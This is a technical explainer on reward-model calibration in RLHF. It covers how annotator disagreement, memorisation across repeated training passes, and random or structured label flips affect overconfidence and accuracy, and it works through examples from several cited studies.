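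A proper loss, such as log-loss, has its lowest expected value when the prediction equals the true probability. *When Does Optimizing a Proper Loss Yield Calibration?* (Błasiok, Gopalan and colleagues, 2023) shows that a model is perfectly calibrated exactly when no function applied to its predictions afterwards would lower its expected proper loss. If a model predicts 90% on a set of pairs and is right on 80% of them, replacing 90% with 80% lowers the average log-loss on that set from 0.545 to 0.500. If no such replacement lowers the loss, every prediction already matches its observed frequency. A calibrated model, such as the one that gives every response the same score, may still be far from the best possible model.

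They then prove a version for approximate calibration, which considers only corrections that move no score gap by more than 4 and vary smoothly with the gap. If s is the most that such a correction can reduce the expected loss, then a smoothed form of calibration error, less strict than ECE, is at most √(s/2). This bound has the same form as the previous one, but s is never larger than δ, and a developer can estimate s with ordinary held-out labels by fitting a correction on half of them and measuring the reduction in loss on the other half. In the 90% example, s is 0.044, so the bound is 15%, while the true error is 10%.

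This explains why many neural networks are calibrated without special effort. A few additional layers could make a gentle correction, so if one would noticeably lower the expected loss, training should already have made it. Simpler models can't make such corrections. Błasiok and colleagues give an example in which one class is spread evenly from −3 to 1 and the other from −1 to 3. The true probability is 0%, 50% or 100% depending on the region, but logistic regression can only fit a smooth curve to these steps, so it is miscalibrated even with unlimited data.

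A Bradley–Terry reward model lies in between. If A scores 1 point above B and B scores 1 point above C, then A must score 2 points above C. The model can shrink all three gaps by the same factor, but it cannot reduce the largest to 1.5 without changing the other two. It therefore cannot make some corrections that would improve its probabilities, however many layers it has.

The argument also assumes that training lowers the expected loss, not just the training loss. Błasiok and colleagues suggest that this assumption holds for language models trained in a single pass over enormous datasets, but not for older image classifiers, which interpolated small ones. In a single pass, each example is new to the model, so lowering the loss on it is close to lowering the expected loss. Anthropic's reward models fit this explanation. They were typically trained on each comparison once and were well calibrated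 on held-out helpfulness pairs, but no one ran the matching experiment with many passes over the same comparisons.

### How low can training error honestly go?

People disagree about which response is better, so even a perfect reward model will mispredict some labels. We can estimate how many from how often labelers agree with each other, and a training error well below that estimate is suspicious.

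Suppose two annotators, drawn independently from the same population, agree on 73% of pairs. Let e be the share of annotators in the minority on a given pair. The two annotators disagree on that pair with probability 2e(1 − e), which averages 27% over all pairs. A model does best by predicting the majority's choice, and it then gets a single annotator's label wrong with probability e.

The average of e depends on how the disagreement is spread. If every pair is equally contentious, then 2e(1 − e) = 0.27 for each of them, and

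e = (1 − √(1 − 2 × 0.27)) / 2 ≈ 0.16

If people instead split evenly on 54% of the pairs and agree completely on the rest, the overall disagreement is still 27%. The best model can only guess on the evenly split pairs, so its error is 0.54 × 0.5 = 27%. Every other way of spreading the disagreement gives an error between those in the two cases. At 80% agreement, the best model's error is between 11% and 20%, and at 90% it is between 5% and 10%.

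*Overfitting or perfect fitting?* (Belkin, Hsu and Mitra, 2018) gives the inequality behind the lower figure for the nearest-neighbour rule, which copies the label of the most similar training example. As the training set grows, that rule's error rate approaches the average of 2e(1 − e), the chance that two independent labels differ. The same reasoning applies to a reward model that has memorised its labels. If other annotators from the same population judged the pairs it trained on, the model would disagree with them on about 27% of those pairs, despite a training error of zero.

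With 73% agreement, a training error far below 16% means that the model has memorised labels it could not have predicted from the responses. At 5% training error, these make up at least one label in nine, apart from small chance variation. Training loss can also reveal memorisation. The lowest possible expected log-loss in this example is between 0.37 and 0.44 nats, so a model could not reach a training loss of 0.1 without memorising labels.

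The calculation has to use the agreement rate for the labels the model trained on, so a dataset that keeps only majority votes or drops close calls has a lower floor. If the annotators wrote the prompts, a model might also use an annotator's writing style to predict that person's preferences, which would let it go below the floor without memorising anything.

The floor also shows why interpolation should harm calibration more in preference data than in image recognition. As confidence approaches 100%, held-out ECE approaches held-out error. For an image classifier with 2% test error, this overconfidence can add at most about 2 points to the ECE. When annotators agree 73% of the time, even the best possible ranking has an error of at least 16%, so the ECE must end up at 16% or more if the model's reward gaps widen without limit. Some of the memorised labels may also be wrong, and fitting them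 can damage the ranking as well.

### Where training error misleads

A model can memorise every label and still give accurate probabilities. Belkin and colleagues analyse a rule that predicts by averaging the labels of nearby training examples. An example's weight in the average grows without limit as the new example approaches it, so the rule returns a training example's own label at that exact point, even if the label is wrong, and returns to the local average a short distance away. In a region where 80% of labels favour the first response, it would predict close to 80% for almost every new pair. They prove that its predictions converge on the true probabilities as the data grows. Memorisation is harmless here because each memorised label affects only a tiny neighbourhood. In a neural network trained with log-loss, the effect isn't confined in this way, because the network's weights that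 widen the score gaps on training pairs also produce the scores for all other pairs.

A model can also be overconfident without having memorised anything. In *Don't Just Blame Over-parametrization for Over-confidence* (unconnected with Anthropic's study), Bai, Mei and colleagues (2021) examined the most favourable case they could find, in which a logistic model generates the labels and logistic regression estimates that model from far more examples than parameters. They proved that the estimated model is overconfident at every confidence level above 50%, by an amount roughly proportional to d/n, the number of parameters divided by the number of examples. A simulation with 100 parameters and 2,000 examples shows the effect clearly.

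Limited data can make the model overconfident in two ways. The estimated weight vector points in a slightly wrong direction, and it can also be too long. Suppose it is 10% too long and 20 degrees off. When the model predicts a gap of 2, the true gap averages 2 × cos 20° / 1.1, or about 1.7. The model assigns a probability of 88% when the true probability is at most 85%, and variation around the average gap pulls the true probability a little closer to 50%.

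The proof assumes normally distributed inputs and no regularisation, and the researchers note that a penalty on large weights generally reduces the error. Overconfidence also depends on the link between scores and probabilities, and they constructed one that makes the fitted model underconfident over part of the range. But the result does hold for the logistic function, which the Bradley–Terry formula uses. A linear reward model with 4,096 features and 44,000 comparisons has a d/n of about 0.09, which is enough for some overconfidence even if its training error is at the floor.

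Clarté, Loureiro and colleagues (2022) found in *On double-descent in uncertainty quantification in overparametrized models* that adding parameters does not always make calibration worse. They studied a two-layer network whose first layer is random and fixed, which let them vary the number of trained parameters while keeping the data the same. The labels were so noisy that even a predictor that knew the true probabilities would be wrong on 33% of cases. In this respect, the data resemble human preferences more than pictures of cars and trucks do.

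With almost no regularisation, overconfidence peaked at the interpolation threshold, where the network first has enough parameters to fit every training label. At the peak, only about half of the predictions made with 75% confidence were right, the greatest overconfidence possible. Adding parameters beyond the threshold reduced the overconfidence. Very few solutions fit the noise when the network is only just large enough to do so, but a larger network has many, some of them much smoother.

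Language models have billions of parameters, and reward-model datasets often contain only tens of thousands of comparisons, so full fine-tuning probably puts a reward model well past the threshold. But methods such as LoRA train far fewer weights, and a short training run uses only part of a model's capacity, so it is hard to say which side of the threshold a particular reward model is on.

How Clarté and colleagues chose the strength of regularisation mattered as much as the number of parameters. When they chose it to minimise test error, the peak in test error disappeared but the peak in miscalibration remained. Choosing it to minimise test loss gave much better probabilities but slightly lower accuracy. They achieved both good accuracy and good calibration by choosing it for accuracy and then applying temperature scaling, which removed the peak in miscalibration and left a calibration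 error of around 0.1% at the 75% level.

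## Do reward models overfit in this way during real training?

Reward models overfit so quickly that developers usually stop training after about one pass over the comparisons. Several groups saw held-out results worsen when they trained a reward model on the same comparisons again. However, they measured loss and accuracy rather than calibration, so the evidence that memorising labels leads to wrong probabilities still comes mostly from experiments with other kinds of model.

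### Repetition within a single pass

OpenAI ran into this kind of overfitting while building InstructGPT, a version of its language model GPT-3 trained with RLHF and described in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022). To collect comparisons faster, the researchers asked labelers to rank between four and nine responses to each prompt. A ranking of K responses yields K(K − 1)/2 pairwise comparisons, so four responses yield 6 and nine yield 36. When the researchers shuffled all these comparisons into one dataset, the reward model overfit after a single pass over it.

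When a labeler ranks K responses, each response appears in K − 1 comparisons, so the model sees it several times in one pass over the comparisons. With nine responses, the model may update its weights on the same text eight times. The labels also overlap, because the eight comparisons between neighbours in the ranking determine the order of all nine responses, and the other 28 labels follow from that order. If the first few updates raise the score of a particular text, the model can get later comparisons right without having learned anything about why the labeler liked it.

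The researchers solved this by using all the comparisons from a prompt in the same update. The model then scores each response only once, which also saves computation. Validation accuracy and log-loss both improved considerably. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* describes this grouping as now typical. Developers also average the loss over each prompt's comparisons, because otherwise a prompt with nine responses would count six times as much as one with four.

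InstructGPT's labelers agreed with each other about 73% of the time. By the calculation in the previous section, even the best possible model would get at least 16% of a single labeler's choices wrong, so a model could fit many of the labels only by memorising them.

### Why rarely compared responses get extreme scores

*Iterative Data Smoothing* (Zhu, Jordan and Jiao, 2024) traces the overfitting to responses that appear in few comparisons. In its example, response 1 has a true score of 1 and responses 2 and 3 have true scores of 0, so people prefer response 1 to either of the others 73% of the time. The dataset has a thousand comparisons of responses 1 and 2, but only one of responses 1 and 3.

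The thousand labels give a good estimate of the first gap. With a single label, one side has a win rate of 100%, and the training loss keeps falling as the gap widens in that direction, so the best-fitting gap is infinite. There is a 73% chance that the fitted model predicts response 1 will beat response 3 with 100% probability, and a 27% chance that it predicts the reverse. Both predictions are far from the true 73% probability that response 1 wins.

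The paper proves that for any dataset size above 500 comparisons, there is a three-response problem in which the fitted model's expected loss has at least a 9% chance of exceeding the minimum by an arbitrarily large amount. The 9% comes from a dataset in which responses 1 and 3 are compared once on average. They are compared exactly once about 37% of the time, and the worse response then wins 27% of the time, so both happen about 10% of the time.

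The example gives each response a separate score, so nothing the model learns about one response affects another. A language model scores response 3 partly on features it shares with other responses, which limits how far one label can move its score. But a response in preference data typically appears in a single comparison, which is the rare case in the example. If every pair were like responses 1 and 3, and the model could set each score freely, it would reach zero training error with complete confidence. It would also disagree with about 39% of new labels for the same pairs, because two independent labels would differ that often (2 × 0.73 × 0.27).

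Zhu and colleagues also use this setting to explain why short training works. If all scores start out equal, the first step of gradient descent changes each score in proportion to the response's wins minus its losses. Response 1 should have about 462 more wins than losses against response 2, while the difference for response 3 is either 1 or -1. Response 1 therefore gets a much higher score than response 3, even if it lost their only comparison.

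This gives the right winner but the wrong probabilities. After that first step, the gap between responses 1 and 2 is about twice the gap between responses 1 and 3, although the true gaps are equal, and no step size makes both correct. Stopping early can therefore protect the ranking but leave the model miscalibrated if training ends before the well-supported gaps converge.

The researchers then tested real language models on Anthropic's helpfulness and harmlessness comparisons. They used a 6-billion-parameter reward model to replace the human labels with new ones, assigned according to the Bradley–Terry formula. They then trained reward models of 125 million, 1 billion and 3 billion parameters on the new labels. With ordinary training, held-out loss began to rise after one or two passes through the data.

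The artificial labels make this a cleaner test than human data would. Every label comes from the same set of scores, so the underlying preferences contain no cycles. There are also no annotator mistakes, and the only noise is the chance variation that the Bradley–Terry formula implies. Repeated training on a limited set of comparisons was enough to raise the held-out loss without cyclic preferences or annotator mistakes.

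### What happens on a second pass

*Command A* (2025), Cohere's technical report on a 111-billion-parameter language model for business use, gives the most drastic description of this overfitting. Cohere found that its reward models tended to memorise heavily and suffered a "catastrophic collapse in performance" on a second pass over the same data. The report gives this finding in one sentence, without a training curve or calibration figure. A collapse in performance suggests more than inflated confidence, because widening every gap between scores by the same factor would not change the ranking.

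Cohere therefore trains in two stages on different data. The first stage is a single pass over about 4 million lower-quality comparisons, relabelled by an ensemble of reward models. The second uses about 350,000 high-quality comparisons and a maximum learning rate less than a tenth of the first stage's. Some labels in the second stage reflect how strongly people preferred a response, and others come from ensembles of models. If an ensemble's label contradicts the human annotation, Cohere moves the pair to the first stage.

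For its most trusted comparisons, Cohere uses a target of 0.999 for the preferred response, or 0.5 if the two are tied. With a target of exactly 1, the loss would keep falling as the gap between the two rewards grew. With 0.999, the loss is lowest at a gap of log(0.999/0.001), or about 6.9, and with 0.5 it is lowest at a gap of zero. The 0.999 target is calibrated only if about one person in a thousand would choose the other response, which may be true for a factual question with a clear answer but is unlikely for a matter of taste.

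Verhoeven, Mishra and Shutova (2026), in *What do Reward Models Memorize?*, measured how much reward models memorise each preference pair. They used two datasets of users' preferences between chatbot responses: PRISM, with about 58,000 pairs, and COMMUNITY, with 137,000. For each dataset, they used LoRA to train a reward model, built on a 1-billion-parameter language model, 25 times, each time on a different subset of the data. Each pair was included in 20 subsets and left out of five. They measured memorisation of a pair by how much more likely the models trained on it were to order it correctly than the models that weren't.

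Held-out loss and accuracy were best after the first of three passes, when accuracy was 65% on PRISM and 72% on COMMUNITY. Training loss dropped sharply after each pass. Every pair is new to the model during the first pass, so a sudden drop when the second begins means the model has memorised something about individual pairs from seeing them once.

In the image network from the previous section, by contrast, held-out accuracy kept improving while held-out loss rose. A plausible reason for the difference is that people disagree far more about preferences than about what an image shows.

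Verhoeven and colleagues also found signs of widening gaps. The models did better on training pairs where the user more strongly preferred one response, but the strength of preference predicted their performance on held-out pairs much less well. The researchers conclude that the models widen the gaps on easy training pairs because this safely lowers the training loss, with little benefit on new pairs. Part of the effect in PRISM may come from the training objective, which uses the strength of each preference, but the pattern also appears in COMMUNITY, where the objective does not use it.

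Models memorised some pairs much more than others. In PRISM, the pairs that models got right only after training on them tended to be those where the user chose a very short response, sometimes a single word. A model that has learned to reward length will favour the wrong response on these pairs, and widening its reward gaps increases the loss. Pairs about politically charged topics, where users might reasonably differ, tended to have middling scores both in training and on held-out data. The models had therefore not fitted every contested label with full confidence, although the researchers call this part of their evidence tentative.

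The study's estimates are noisy because they use five held-out models per pair, and the links it found between features and memorisation are correlations. A smaller run with a larger model from the same family led to the same conclusions, but commercial reward models are often many times larger still.

### The same pressure in direct preference optimisation

Direct preference optimisation (DPO) trains a language model on comparisons without first building a separate reward model. The language model itself implies a score for each response:

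implied score = β × log(current probability / starting probability)

Here β is again the weight of the penalty for moving away from the starting model. DPO applies the same logistic loss to the gaps between these implied scores, so it also pushes those gaps wider.

*A General Theoretical Paradigm to Understand Learning from Human Preferences* (Gheshlaghi Azar, Rowland and colleagues, 2024) analyses the extreme case of that pressure, where one response always beats another in the data. The Bradley–Terry formula can then match the data only with an infinite score gap, which the language model can produce only by giving the losing response a probability of zero. This is true for every positive β, so the penalty that should keep the model close to its starting point no longer does so.

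This can happen when a preference only looks certain in the data. If 80% of people prefer a response, three annotators will all choose it about half the time (0.8³ = 51%), and a single annotator's choice will always look like a 100% preference. The reward gap that best fits such data is infinite, but the correct gap for an 80% preference is 1.39.

The same paper gives a reason to expect less trouble from ordinary reward models. Its researchers observe that a separately trained reward model underfits the data when every recorded preference is 0% or 100%, because training never reaches the infinite scores that would fit best and developers often add regularisation. Calibration can require underfitting the labels, as with the gap of 1.1 in the previous section's table. The paper does not measure calibration, but its observation is consistent with Anthropic's good results after a single pass.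 Cohere's collapse on the second pass suggests that a little extra training can be enough to lose this protection.

### How much of the damage is miscalibration?

Researchers have measured memorisation of training pairs, rising held-out loss and falling held-out accuracy in reward models. The evidence that ECE rises with these signs of overfitting comes instead from Carrell and colleagues' image classifiers and a language model that Xie and colleagues fine-tuned on multiple-choice questions. ECE figures for reward models, such as those from Peng and colleagues or *Learning Ordinal Probabilistic Reward from Preferences*, compare different models. They include only one value per model, so they don't show how calibration changes from one pass over the training data to the next.

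Held-out loss is an imperfect substitute for a measure of calibration because it can rise when the model becomes less accurate or when it becomes overconfident. Suppose a reward model orders 72% of new pairs correctly and gives each prediction 72% confidence. It is perfectly calibrated, with a loss of 0.593. If further training lowers both its accuracy and its confidence to 65%, the loss rises to 0.647 but the model is still perfectly calibrated. If accuracy instead stays at 72% and confidence rises to 85%, the loss is almost the same, at 0.648, but the ECE is now 13%. Readers therefore can't tell these cases apart from a published curve of held-out loss alone.

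If a reward model's held-out loss rises clearly above 0.693, the model must be miscalibrated, whatever its accuracy. A model that gives every pair a probability of 50% has a loss of log 2, or 0.693, and no calibrated model can have a higher expected loss.

Rising held-out loss also matters less for models that write text than for models that score it. When OpenAI trained InstructGPT on example responses written by labelers, validation loss got worse after one pass, but OpenAI continued for 16 because human ratings and reward-model scores kept improving. *Data Repetition Beats Data Scaling in Long-CoT Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2026) reports a similar result for a 7-billion-parameter language model trained on long worked reasoning. With more passes, its training loss approached zero and its validation loss rose, while its benchmark results improved until it had memorised nearly all the data.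 People judge these models by the text they produce, which can get better even as the probabilities get worse, whereas they use a reward model for the scores that determine its probabilities.

Good calibration on held-out comparisons does not guarantee a good language model either. Suppose response 3 in the earlier example wins its only comparison. The reward model's prediction for that pair is wrong by 73 percentage points, but such pairs make up only one in 1,001 comparisons, so they add less than 0.1 percentage points to the ECE. A language model trained purely to maximise the score would still produce response 3 every time.

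Zhu and colleagues saw a similar failure. They trained language models against the version of each reward model with the lowest held-out loss, so they avoided the later passes where the loss rose. They scored the quality of the responses with the larger reward model that had supplied the labels. With an ordinarily trained reward model, these scores still began to fall within a few thousand steps.

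## What does label noise do to calibration?

Random labelling errors pull recorded preference rates toward 50%. A reward model that learns these rates becomes underconfident about people's true preferences, while one that memorises the wrong labels becomes overconfident. The same model can be overconfident when judged against the recorded labels and underconfident when judged against the true preferences.

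### How random flips change the probabilities

Suppose a share p of annotators would choose response A over B on careful reflection, and a slip then reverses each label with probability ε. Real differences between annotators belong in p, and only mistakes belong in ε. A ends up as the recorded winner if the annotator prefers A and makes no slip, or prefers B and does. The recorded preference rate is

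q = (1 − ε)p + ε(1 − p) = ε + (1 − 2ε)p

If 90% of people prefer A and labeling mistakes reverse 20% of labels, the share of recorded labels that favor A is q = 0.2 + 0.6 × 0.9 = 0.74. Log-loss is lowest when the model predicts this share, so the best-fitting score gap falls from 2.20 to 1.05. The table shows how three models would perform on new pairs of this kind, assuming each still scores A higher.

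| How the model fits the labels | Confidence in A | Compared with new recorded labels (74%) | Compared with true preferences (90%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Learns the recorded rate | 74% | Calibrated | Underconfident by 16 points |
| Memorises some labels | 82% | Overconfident by 8 points | Underconfident by 8 points |
| Memorises all labels | Near 100% | Overconfident by 26 points | Overconfident by 10 points |

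If fitting the wrong labels also damages the ranking, the overconfidence in the last row is worse on both counts.

Held-out labels usually come from the same annotators as the training labels and contain the same kinds of errors, so the first model would pass a standard calibration test. Collecting more labels for each pair would not help either, because if slips are independent, A's share of the votes settles at 74% however many people vote. That 74% could arise because 74% of people prefer A and nobody slips, because 80% prefer A and slips reverse 10% of labels, or because 90% prefer A and slips reverse 20%. Telling these cases apart requires separate information about the error rate, which could come from asking annotators to judge some pairs again more carefully.

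Random label flips are different from the randomness that the Bradley–Terry model already assumes. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, used a 70-billion-parameter reward model in place of human annotators and drew a winner for each of 300,000 response pairs according to the Bradley–Terry formula. About a third of the labels (33.6%) favored the lower-scoring response. A reward model that learned the original scores would still be perfectly calibrated to these labels. Flipping a random 20% of the labels would raise that share only to about 40%, but the original scores would then be overconfident about the labels.

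Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017) allowed for such flips in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, an early paper on training agents from human comparisons. They assumed a 10% chance that the annotator answers at random. A random answer is right half the time, so this is the same as ε = 0.05, and the predicted probability of any label never exceeds 95%.

### Why uniform noise does not fit the Bradley–Terry formula

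Label flips shrink large reward gaps more than small ones. With ε = 0.2, A is recorded as the preferred response at most 80% of the time, even if everyone prefers it, so no recorded gap can exceed 1.39. A very small gap shrinks to about 60% of its size (a factor of 1 − 2ε).

This breaks the additivity that the Bradley–Terry model requires. With ε = 0.2, true gaps of 1 between A and B, 1 between B and C, and 2 between A and C become 0.57, 0.57 and 0.99. But scores that match the first two gaps must put A 1.14 points above C, so no scores can match all three.

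If each pair is compared equally often, the best compromise is gaps of 0.52, 0.52 and 1.04, and each predicted probability is off by only about one percentage point. The error grows when the differences in quality are larger. If the true gaps are 3, 3 and 6, the recorded gaps are 1.22, 1.22 and 1.38, and the best compromise is 0.90, 0.90 and 1.80. The model then predicts 71% where the recorded rate is 77%, and 86% where it is 80%. It is miscalibrated on its own training labels by about six points, even with unlimited data and no memorisation.

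Temperature scaling cannot undo the distortion because it multiplies every recorded gap by the same factor. Restoring the true gaps would require a factor of about 1.8 where the true gap is 1, 2.0 where it is 2, and 4.4 where it is 6.

### What happens when researchers flip labels on purpose

Shen and colleagues flipped varying shares of the labels at random in four public preference datasets: Anthropic's helpfulness and harmlessness comparisons, UltraFeedback, user votes from the chatbot ranking site LMSYS, and the safety dataset PKU-SafeRLHF. They trained reward models on each dataset, starting from four language models with 350 million to 7 billion parameters. Accuracy fell little until they had flipped 30% to 40% of the labels.

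With 30% of the labels flipped, models trained on UltraFeedback kept 93% to 95% of the accuracy they had reached on the original labels. The range was 92% to 95% for the LMSYS votes, 85% to 94% for PKU-SafeRLHF and 79% to 93% for Anthropic's data. These percentages overstate how much the models learned from the noisy labels, because guessing is right half the time. If a model had reached 65% accuracy on the original labels, guessing would keep 77% of that, so a model that kept 79% would have learned almost nothing.

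The flip formula shows why accuracy usually holds up despite label noise. With ε = 0.3, a true rate of 90% becomes 66% and a true rate of 60% becomes 54%. Every recorded rate stays on the same side of 50%, so the noisy labels still favour the same response in each pair. But flips shrink each rate's distance from 50% by the factor 1 − 2ε, so the model needs more labels. For pairs that are not too one-sided, estimating the true rate equally well takes about 1/(1 − 2ε)² times as many comparisons, or about 3 times as many at 20% flips, 6 times at 30% and 25 times at 40%.

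Flipping 30% of the labels is thus roughly like discarding five-sixths of the dataset. Shen and colleagues found that 10% to 25% of the comparisons in several of these datasets were enough to reach over 95% of the full accuracy, so these datasets can lose that much data with little loss of accuracy. Anthropic's data is a partial exception, because it had this redundancy too but included the worst result under noise.

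The flips had a larger effect on confidence. On RewardBench, predicted probabilities moved closer to 50% as the noise increased, fastest for models trained on Anthropic's data and the LMSYS votes. The researchers suggest that Anthropic's labels may already have contained more noise. For a 7-billion-parameter model trained on UltraFeedback, the ECE on RewardBench fell from 0.183 with the original labels to 0.086 with 30% of them flipped.

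Flipping labels lowered the model's confidence much more than its accuracy, which reduces the ECE only if the model was already overconfident. A model calibrated on UltraFeedback can easily be overconfident on RewardBench, where the responses and labels differ, so this result does not show that noise makes reward models better calibrated.

Suppose a model predicts 90% on a group of pairs. This is correct for the population that labelled its training data, but on similar pairs in a benchmark the model is right only 75% of the time, so its ECE there is 0.15. Training on labels with 20% flips lowers the prediction to 74% and the benchmark ECE to 0.01, provided the model still ranks the responses the same way. However, the model is now underconfident by 16 points for the original population. With 30% flips, the prediction falls to 66% and the benchmark ECE rises to 0.09. The noise level that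 gives the lowest ECE therefore depends on how overconfident the model was on the benchmark. Dividing the original model's score gaps by 2.1 would have had the same effect as the 20% flips, without changing any labels.

### Would annotators notice a wrong label?

Wu (2026), in *Aligning to Illusions*, tested how well people monitor their own labels, using a method from psychology called choice blindness. The experimenter secretly swaps the option a participant chose and sees whether the participant objects. Wu asked 50 crowdworkers to compare 20 pairs of responses each, taken from Anthropic's data. After four of the 20 comparisons, Wu showed participants the response they had rejected, told them they had chosen it and asked them to explain why it was better. Participants objected in only 18 of these 200 trials, so 91% of the swaps went unnoticed, and 39 of the 50 participants missed all four.

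The 91% doesn't measure how often annotators record the wrong preference, because participants had already made their choices when the responses were swapped. In 69 of the 200 trials, the explanation matched the response the participant had originally chosen, which suggests that some memory of the choice remained. In 42, it drew on the response that had been swapped in, and in 71 it was too vague to assign to either. The result suggests that asking annotators to explain their recorded choices would catch few errors.

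Participants' original choices agreed with the dataset's labels only 56% of the time, which is a better clue to the error rate. If every pair had one right answer and mistakes were equally common in both sets of labels, the error rate would be about a third. Some of the disagreement surely reflects real differences in preference, so the error rate is probably lower.

Wu then trained reward models based on DeBERTa-v3-base (86 million parameters) and Gemma-2-2B (2 billion) on all 160,800 of Anthropic's training comparisons. Wu flipped 10%, 20%, 30% or 50% of the training labels and tested the models on 8,552 comparisons with the original labels. Wu measured the strength of the reward signal as the average margin by which the preferred response outscored the other. The margin halved at 16% flipped labels in the smaller model and at 33% in the larger one.

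Accuracy fell much more slowly. In the smaller model it dropped by 0.9 percentage points when 10% of labels were flipped, 2.5 at 20%, 4.5 at 30% and 17.4 at 50%, where the labels carry no information. The paper's summary describes accuracy as "virtually unchanged", which is fair at 10%, but at 30% the model had lost about a quarter of its advantage over guessing.

The formula predicts that flipping 25% of labels will halve small gaps, and that flipping fewer is enough to halve large ones. The smaller model's gap could therefore plausibly have halved at 16% if many of its gaps were large or if ranking errors also reduced the average. The larger model's result is more surprising because it kept half its original gap at 33% flips, while a model that learns the recorded rates should keep no more than about 35%. If it was calibrated before the flips, it must have been overconfident about the noisy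 labels afterwards. This is an inference, since Wu did not measure ECE.

Other results suggest that label noise lowers confidence generally rather than causing memorisation. The share of test pairs ordered correctly with high confidence fell from 39% with the original labels to almost zero when half were flipped, while confident errors did not become more common. This fits the training procedure, which used each comparison only once.

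The ranking also changed more than the accuracy did. With 10% of labels flipped, the model reversed its order on 11% of the test pairs, but accuracy fell by less than one percentage point. The original model must have been right on only about 54% of the reversed pairs, which is little better than chance.

Label noise weakened some of what the model had learned more than the rest. The correlation between a response's score and its length rose from 0.16 with the original labels to 0.29 with 30% of them flipped. Even with half the labels flipped, the model tended to rank longer responses higher. A reward model trained on noisy labels can therefore give probabilities that are reasonable on average but wrong in opposite directions for long and short responses.

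Wu also used the reward models to pick the best of up to 64 responses to each of 200 prompts, and judged the picks with the model trained on the original labels. With 50% of labels flipped, the picks were no better than random ones, although the noisy model's scores for them rose steadily with the number of candidates. The expected maximum score rises with more candidates even when scores are unrelated to quality, so the rise is not evidence of better picks.

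### When the error rate depends on the pair

Annotators probably mislabel some pairs more often than others. They may make more mistakes on near-ties, on long responses, or when they are tired. These causes affect calibration differently.

Label noise can be most benign when errors are concentrated on near-ties. Suppose haste doubles the spread of the random part of an annotator's judgments, which still follows a logistic distribution. This halves every score gap, so a true preference of 90% becomes 75%, and one of 60% becomes 55%. In the flip formula, this corresponds to an error rate of about 25% when 60% of people prefer A, 19% when 90% do and 8% when 99% do. The halved gaps still add up as the Bradley–Terry model requires, and doubling them restores the true probabilities. Errors that follow this pattern are therefore easier to correct than uniform flips.

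Wu, by contrast, argues that ambiguous pairs contribute most to what a reward model learns. In Wu's experiment, flipping all labels on the 30% of pairs with the smallest score gaps (near-ties) nearly destroyed the reward signal, while flipping the 30% with the largest gaps left it mostly intact. The smaller model ordered 40% of test pairs differently from the model trained on the original labels in the first case, and 23% in the second.

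The finding that flipped labels do less harm on clear pairs than on close ones is hard to reconcile with the loss function. Reversing every label on a pair changes a 55% preference for A to 45%, but a 90% preference to 10%. The loss also has its largest gradient on pairs that the model confidently ranks against the label, so flips on clear pairs should do more harm. The finding needs to be replicated independently before anyone relies on it.

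Wu also reports that language models used as judges were more likely to accept a false statement about their earlier choice when their preference was weak. But the study counted a preference as weak if it contradicted the human label, which is not the same as a near-tie.

Fatigue has a simpler effect, because the text doesn't show a reward model how tired the annotator was. If slips reverse 5% of labels early in a session and 35% later on, and annotators see the pairs in random order, the model is trained on a mixture of the two. The flip formula is linear in the flip rate ε, so this mixture gives the same recorded rates as uniform noise at the average rate of 20%.

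Length is different because it is part of the model's input. Suppose 90% of people prefer the better response whether the responses are short or long, but slips reverse 5% of the labels on short pairs and 35% on long ones. The labels then favor the better response in 86% of short pairs and 62% of long ones. A flexible model will learn both rates and wrongly predict that people prefer the better response less often when the responses are long.

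A developer who knows only the average error rate might try to recover the true preferences with p = (q − 0.2)/0.6. For long pairs this gives 70%, which is still 20 points too low, so a model trained with this correction would remain underconfident on them. For short pairs it gives an impossible 110%. The model would become overconfident on these pairs and keep widening the gap, because no finite gap can produce a recorded rate of 86% if the error rate is assumed to be 20%.

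*When Human Preferences Flip* (Xu, Ye and colleagues, 2025) therefore gives each pair its own error rate in the flip formula. A logistic model estimates this rate from the lengths of the two responses, how predictable their text is to the language model, and the scores. Xu, Ye and colleagues learned the error rates while training language models with DPO.

To test the method, they simulated errors in UltraFeedback. They used a formula to assign each pair a probability of error based on its features, then flipped the label of every pair above 80%. They adjusted the formula so that this flipped the desired share of the data. The table shows how often a 1-billion-parameter model's implied scores agreed with the original labels on held-out pairs.

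| Labels flipped | Ordinary DPO | One correction for all pairs | Separate correction for each pair |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 68.2% | 70.1% | 73.1% |
| 10% | 61.8% | 65.9% | 67.2% |
| 20% | 58.6% | 61.7% | 69.8% |
| 30% | 55.4% | 56.9% | 71.0% |
| 40% | 51.9% | 47.7% | 70.8% |

At 30% flips, ordinary DPO had lost about 70% of its advantage over guessing. Shen and colleagues flipped the same share of UltraFeedback's labels at random, and their models kept at least 93% of their accuracy. The models and training methods differ, but the pattern of errors is a likely reason for the contrast. Random flips at a rate below 50% never change which response wins more often. When certain kinds of pair are almost always flipped, their labels consistently favour the worse response, and a model can learn to favour it too. If ε is 0.8 on some pairs, a response that is truly preferred 90% of the time is recorded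 as preferred only 26% of the time. A model that learns this rate is calibrated to the labels but ranks the two responses in the wrong order.

The test favours the new method, because the simulated errors follow the kind of formula the method assumes. Xu and colleagues prove that training recovers the right preferences if the error rates are known, and that it can learn the error rates if the preferences are known. Neither proof covers learning both from the same labels. The labels for one pair fit many combinations of preference and error rate, as in the earlier example of a 74% recorded rate, so the method depends on its assumption about which features cause errors. They measured accuracy and the quality of generated text, but not calibration.

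### Errors in the strength of a preference

Some datasets also record how strongly an annotator prefers a response, and an error in that strength is less serious than a reversed preference. In *Beyond Binary Preferences*, Afsharrad, Zhou and colleagues (2026) trained an 8-billion-parameter reward model on HelpSteer2, whose labels run from −3 (the first response is much worse) to +3 (much better). Their method learns thresholds that divide the score gap between two responses into these seven levels. To test its robustness, they replaced some labels with a random level or shifted them by one level. The table gives average accuracy on RewardBench.

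| Labels changed | Replaced with a random level | Moved by one level |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 84.3% | 84.3% |
| 25% | 80.4% | 82.8% |
| 50% | 75.7% | 82.9% |
| 75% | 72.2% | 80.8% |
| 100% | 53.2% | 84.6% |

Replacing a label that expresses a preference with a random one of the seven levels reverses the preference three times in seven. Replacing 75% of the labels therefore reverses about 32% of preferences, close to the 30% that Shen and colleagues flipped. Moving a label by one level never reverses a preference, though it can turn a slight preference into a tie or a tie into a slight preference.

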